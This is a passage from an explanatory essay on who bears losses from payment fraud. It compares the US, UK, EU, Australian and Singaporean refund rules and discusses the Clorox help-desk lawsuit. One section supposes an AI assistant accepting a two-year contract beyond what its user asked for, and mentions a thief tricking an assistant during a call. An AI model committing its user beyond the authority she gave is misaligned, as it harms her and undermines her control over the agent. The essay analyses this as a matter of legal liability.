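The appeal judges seemed receptive to Citibank at the hearing on 6 April 2026, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). They hadn't ruled a month later, when *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (Cozen O'Connor, 2026) appeared. A win for New York would make banks refund more online wires, but the exception for phone conversations would remain.

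James is also suing the operator of Zelle, a payment service owned by large US banks, over more than $1 billion in scams. A New York judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, according to *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026).

### Britain's refund rule

British banks must refund unauthorised payments, including those made by phone, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. They can deduct an excess of up to £35. Since 7 October 2024 they have also had to refund most customers who were tricked into paying. This newer rule covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, for payments between UK accounts over the two main bank-transfer systems. The sending and receiving banks split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. They can deduct an excess of up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but not if they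 judge the customer vulnerable.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule for most of these payments, commissioned a study of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the industry's name for a payment the customer was tricked into) found that:

- The value of these scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year.
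- Refunds rose from 54 to 65 percent of the money lost.
- The new controls and paperwork cost banks and other payment companies an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year.
- The share refunded varied between companies from 21 to 94 percent, partly because of how they recorded claims.

The regulator's own figure is higher, with victims getting back 88 percent of the money they lost, or £316 million, over the first 18 months (PSR, 2026). It leaves out claims outside the rule, such as those for payments abroad.

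The study has no comparison group, because the rule applied to every company at once. Its best evidence is that companies with the most fraud beforehand improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since companies with the highest rates one year tend to have lower rates the next, but chance alone is unlikely to explain cuts that large.

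Some fraud may have moved to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses from those scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net reduction in losses would be £34 million a year, less than the rule costs. Frontier Economics couldn't say how much of the increase the rule caused, and thinks overseas scams would have grown even without it.

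Losses from these scams rose 22 percent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures come from UK Finance, which counts a scam when a bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to notice, so part of the rise may come from older frauds. But Frontier's data end in 2025, so they can't rule out a real increase in 2026.

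The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) planned to consult on changes in December 2026 and decide by May 2027, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). The topics include how banks should judge a customer's carelessness.

### Rules elsewhere

In most of the European Union, people tricked into paying still bear the loss unless their bank chooses to help. In Ireland, such scams cost €74.8 million and made up more than 45 percent of payment fraud by value, up from 35 percent in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. The article covers a Central Bank of Ireland review published on 4 December 2026.

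EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. If a fraudster posing as a customer's bank gets her to approve a payment, the bank will have to refund her, provided she reports the fraud to the police and the bank and didn't commit fraud herself or act with gross negligence. This duty will take effect only after a long transition, so it doesn't help victims in 2026. It also wouldn't have helped Massimo Moratti, because his caller posed as a minister, not his bank.

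Australia and Singapore base refunds on whether companies, including phone companies, met their duties. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of February 2025 lets victims seek compensation from a bank, phone company or online platform that failed in its duties to prevent scams. The duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024 and covers phishing, where a thief uses a fake website or message to get a customer's login details. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, the bank pays for the loss. If only the phone company failed, it pays, and if neither failed, the customer pays. The framework excludes customers who gave their details directly to a caller, so it offers little to victims of voice fraud.

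| Place | Unauthorised payment | Payment the customer was tricked into | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bank pays above a small amount; for transfers ordered by phone, it depends on the security procedure | Customer usually pays | Citibank case concerns online wires |
| Britain | Bank pays, less up to £35 | The two banks pay half each, up to £85,000 | In force; regulator planning changes |
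| European Union | Bank pays, less up to €50 | Customer usually pays; bank will pay if the fraudster posed as the bank | New rule not yet in effect |
| Australia | Bank usually pays, unless the customer contributed | A company that failed in its duties pays | Act passed in 2025; duties depend on designation |
| Singapore | For phishing, bank or phone company pays if it failed in its duties | Customer usually pays | In force since December 2024 |

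None of these refund rules would have covered Arup or Fideuram, which were large companies whose own staff made the payments.

### Clorox and its help desk

No refund rule applies when a false caller gets a password, so the companies involved have to rely on their contracts. Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, for $380 million plus punitive damages. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes Clorox's allegations about the calls.

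On 11 August 2023 a caller posing as an employee asked for a password reset. The technician told him to connect to the company's private network, and he said he had no password for that either. The technician reset both without checking who he was. The caller then said his login codes weren't working, and the technician reset those too. In two more calls that day, again without an identity check, he got further resets and had the phone number that received the employee's codes changed.

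After gathering information inside the network, the intruder used the same method to take over the account of an IT security employee who had wider permissions. Clorox says it noticed the intruder after three hours, but it still had to shut down its systems and take orders by hand.

Clorox had told the help desk to use an identity-checking tool or, if that wasn't available, to ask for the manager's name and the employee's username. It also required technicians to email the employee and the manager after each reset, which Clorox says they didn't do. The fallback questions were weak because an impostor could learn both answers. The emails might have stopped the attack early, because they would have reached the real employee whatever the caller said.

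Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, that it performed them reasonably, and that it didn't manage Clorox's security, which it called "inept". This defence has some merit, because a company whose whole network is at risk from one reset could have added more protection inside the network. But if the recordings match the complaint, the technicians skipped even the weak questions.

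Clorox's 2013 contract with Cognizant caps the damages Cognizant can owe, except for gross negligence. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim, treating password resets as critical security work. In March 2026 the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The judge hasn't decided whether Clorox's account is true. Clorox has received $100 million from its insurers, so part of even a full award would go to repaying them if their policies require it.

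### When an agent agrees to the wrong thing

A phone call can cause a loss even when nobody is trying to steal. Suppose Hallam tells her AI assistant to get her internet bill reduced, and it accepts a two-year contract with a $240 charge for leaving early. She didn't want the contract, and the company wants to enforce it.

If the assistant were a human delegate, a court would first look at what Hallam had allowed. An instruction to "get my bill reduced" might or might not cover agreeing to a two-year commitment. If it didn't, the commitment would bind her only if something she said or did gave the company good reason to believe the delegate could agree to it, which is called apparent authority. Delegates can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it, so a clerk who accepts a contract on the caller's word alone risks leaving the company unable to enforce it.

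Software isn't legally a person, however, and American law has tended to treat it as the user's tool. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which says that people can form contracts through "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the terms. The drafters' comments say that whoever uses such a tool is generally responsible for the results. On that view, Hallam is bound by her assistant's "yes" much as she would be by a badly worded email.

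The federal E-SIGN Act is more cautious. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable. Legislators wrote these statutes around 2000 for ordering systems and websites, and it is unclear how far they apply to a spoken conversation.

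The two approaches would often give the same answer, because contract law also protects someone who made a mistake that the other side knew or should have known about. A model law that the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted in 2024 offers countries a similar rule for automated systems. A party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known that.

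| What the internet company knew | Is Hallam likely to be bound? |
|---|---|
| She had told it that the assistant could change her plan | Yes |
| Her credential covered only a dispute about one charge | No |
| The assistant said it was allowed to agree | Doubtful under agency law; more likely if the assistant counts as her tool |
| The clerk noticed that the assistant had misunderstood the offer | No |
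| It sent her the new terms, and she kept paying the lower price for months | Probably, because she accepted the deal afterwards |

Courts have not yet settled how the third row applies to consumers' assistants. The question matters less in Britain and the EU, where consumers can cancel most contracts made by phone within 14 days.

Banks have begun to decide who pays through their customer agreements. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, updated in November 2026, makes the customer solely responsible for whatever an outside AI agent tells the bank to do, even if the instructions "exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave it. The bank also accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had permission. These terms cover online banking, but a bank could write similar ones for phone calls.

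The clause may be close to existing law. Under the commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives another person her card or password is liable for everything that person does with it, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop. If software counts as a person under this rule, Hallam is liable when her assistant goes beyond what she allowed, and if it counts as a tool, the payments are her own. The question is harder if a thief tricks the assistant during a call, because Hallam didn't decide to pay him but he never had her password either. Lawyers expect litigation over such questions as banks try to keep agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

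The developer may avoid most of the liability. Grok Bot's terms, for example, make the customer responsible for the bot's actions. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, not the loss from an expensive contract.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

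Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. In the earlier callback example, each request to pay a new payee put £3 at risk on average, and a callback cost £2. If customers bear the loss, the bank saves £2 by skipping the callback while they lose £3 on average, so making the bank bear the loss gives it a reason to call.

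When an impostor deceives an institution directly, the case for making the institution pay is clear. The customer isn't on the line and can't stop the fraud, but the clerk can call her to check. The law already puts most of this loss on banks, although the US exception for phone conversations weakens that protection by letting a bank contest liability based on its security procedure.

Deciding who should pay is harder when the customer makes the payment, because several parties could have prevented the loss. Suppose a short conversation about the purpose of a payment costs the sending bank £2 and would prevent an average loss of £3. Under Britain's rule the sending bank bears half the loss, £1.50, so it saves money by skipping the conversation. Making it bear the whole loss would fix this, but the receiving bank would then have less reason to close the accounts that criminals use to collect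 money. Frontier Economics found that the rule created the clearest new incentive for receiving banks, which hadn't previously been liable. A better rule might make a bank that skipped a required check pay the whole loss, and split the loss equally if neither bank skipped one, though banks would then argue more about what each had done.

Rules on who pays should cover phone companies too, because institutions that rely on a customer's number can't correct a phone company's mistake. Australia and Singapore have started from the idea that phone companies should share losses they could have prevented.

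Suppose that one in 100 negotiations over Hallam's internet contract ends in an unwanted commitment costing $240, an average of $2.40 per call. She could check the transcript of a 25-minute call, but that would take five minutes of her time, worth about $2. The developer could have the software ask her before accepting any commitment, which would take her perhaps ten seconds, worth 7 cents. For a few cents, the company could text her the terms and let her cancel within a week. Either safeguard would cost far less than relying on Hallam to find the mistake.

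The company should bear the loss if it didn't send the terms, and Hallam should bear it if she received them and let the week pass. The developer should compensate her if she had told the assistant to ask first and it didn't. She should also be responsible for the assistant's choices within any permission she knowingly gave, such as to accept any plan under $60 a month. This division gives each party a reason to take the precaution that only it can take.

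### Carelessness, blocked payments and small charities

British evidence so far doesn't show that customers become careless when they know they'll get their money back, as banks often warn. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims by value for lack of caution, and the regulator saw no sign that people had become significantly less careful. But banks told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers was hard to use, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. Only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund rule existed, so carelessness may increase as more people learn about it. Still, 85 percent of victims in a survey reported long-term effects, so a refund doesn't undo all the harm of being scammed, and a large excess would penalize careful victims as well as careless ones.

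The worry about blocked payments is better founded, because a bank that pays for every fraud but not for the payments it wrongly refuses will refuse too many. Suppose one of 100 suspicious payments is false and would cost the bank £6,000, while blocking a genuine one costs the customer £100. Blocking all 100 saves the bank £6,000 but costs its customers £9,900. Frontier found that extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments and that use of the main transfer system kept growing, but neither finding shows how many people's rent arrived late as a result.

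Part of the answer is to make banks pay both when they believe a false caller and when they wrongly delay or refuse a genuine one. British banks may now hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, but must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer. Similarly, if a bank bears every loss an AI assistant causes, it will refuse to talk to assistants. If the bank has checked an assistant's credential and stayed within its scope, the customer or the developer should bear the loss from the assistant's bad decision.

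In Britain, a small charity tricked into paying a false grantee can usually get its money back, up to £85,000. In the US, Regulation E doesn't help because a charity's account isn't a consumer account, and Article 4A doesn't help because the charity's own staff ordered the payment. If the charity had promised the grant, it will probably still owe the money to the real grantee and may have to pay twice.

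If losses should fall on whoever can most easily prevent them, the charity should bear this one, since only it could have rung the grantee. But an £8,000 loss could close a small charity, even one that could easily have prevented it. Frontier Economics found that even among British payment companies, refund costs rose unevenly, by less than 0.5 percent of revenue for most but by 2.6 percent for one.

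A reasonable compromise is to limit a small organisation's liability if it rang the grantee on the number in the grant agreement and wrote down the result, and to have the receiving bank bear the rest of the loss. Insurance could cover the same loss on the same condition. The check takes twenty minutes of a worker's time, which costs about £5, and a charity with two staff can afford that each time a grantee changes banks.
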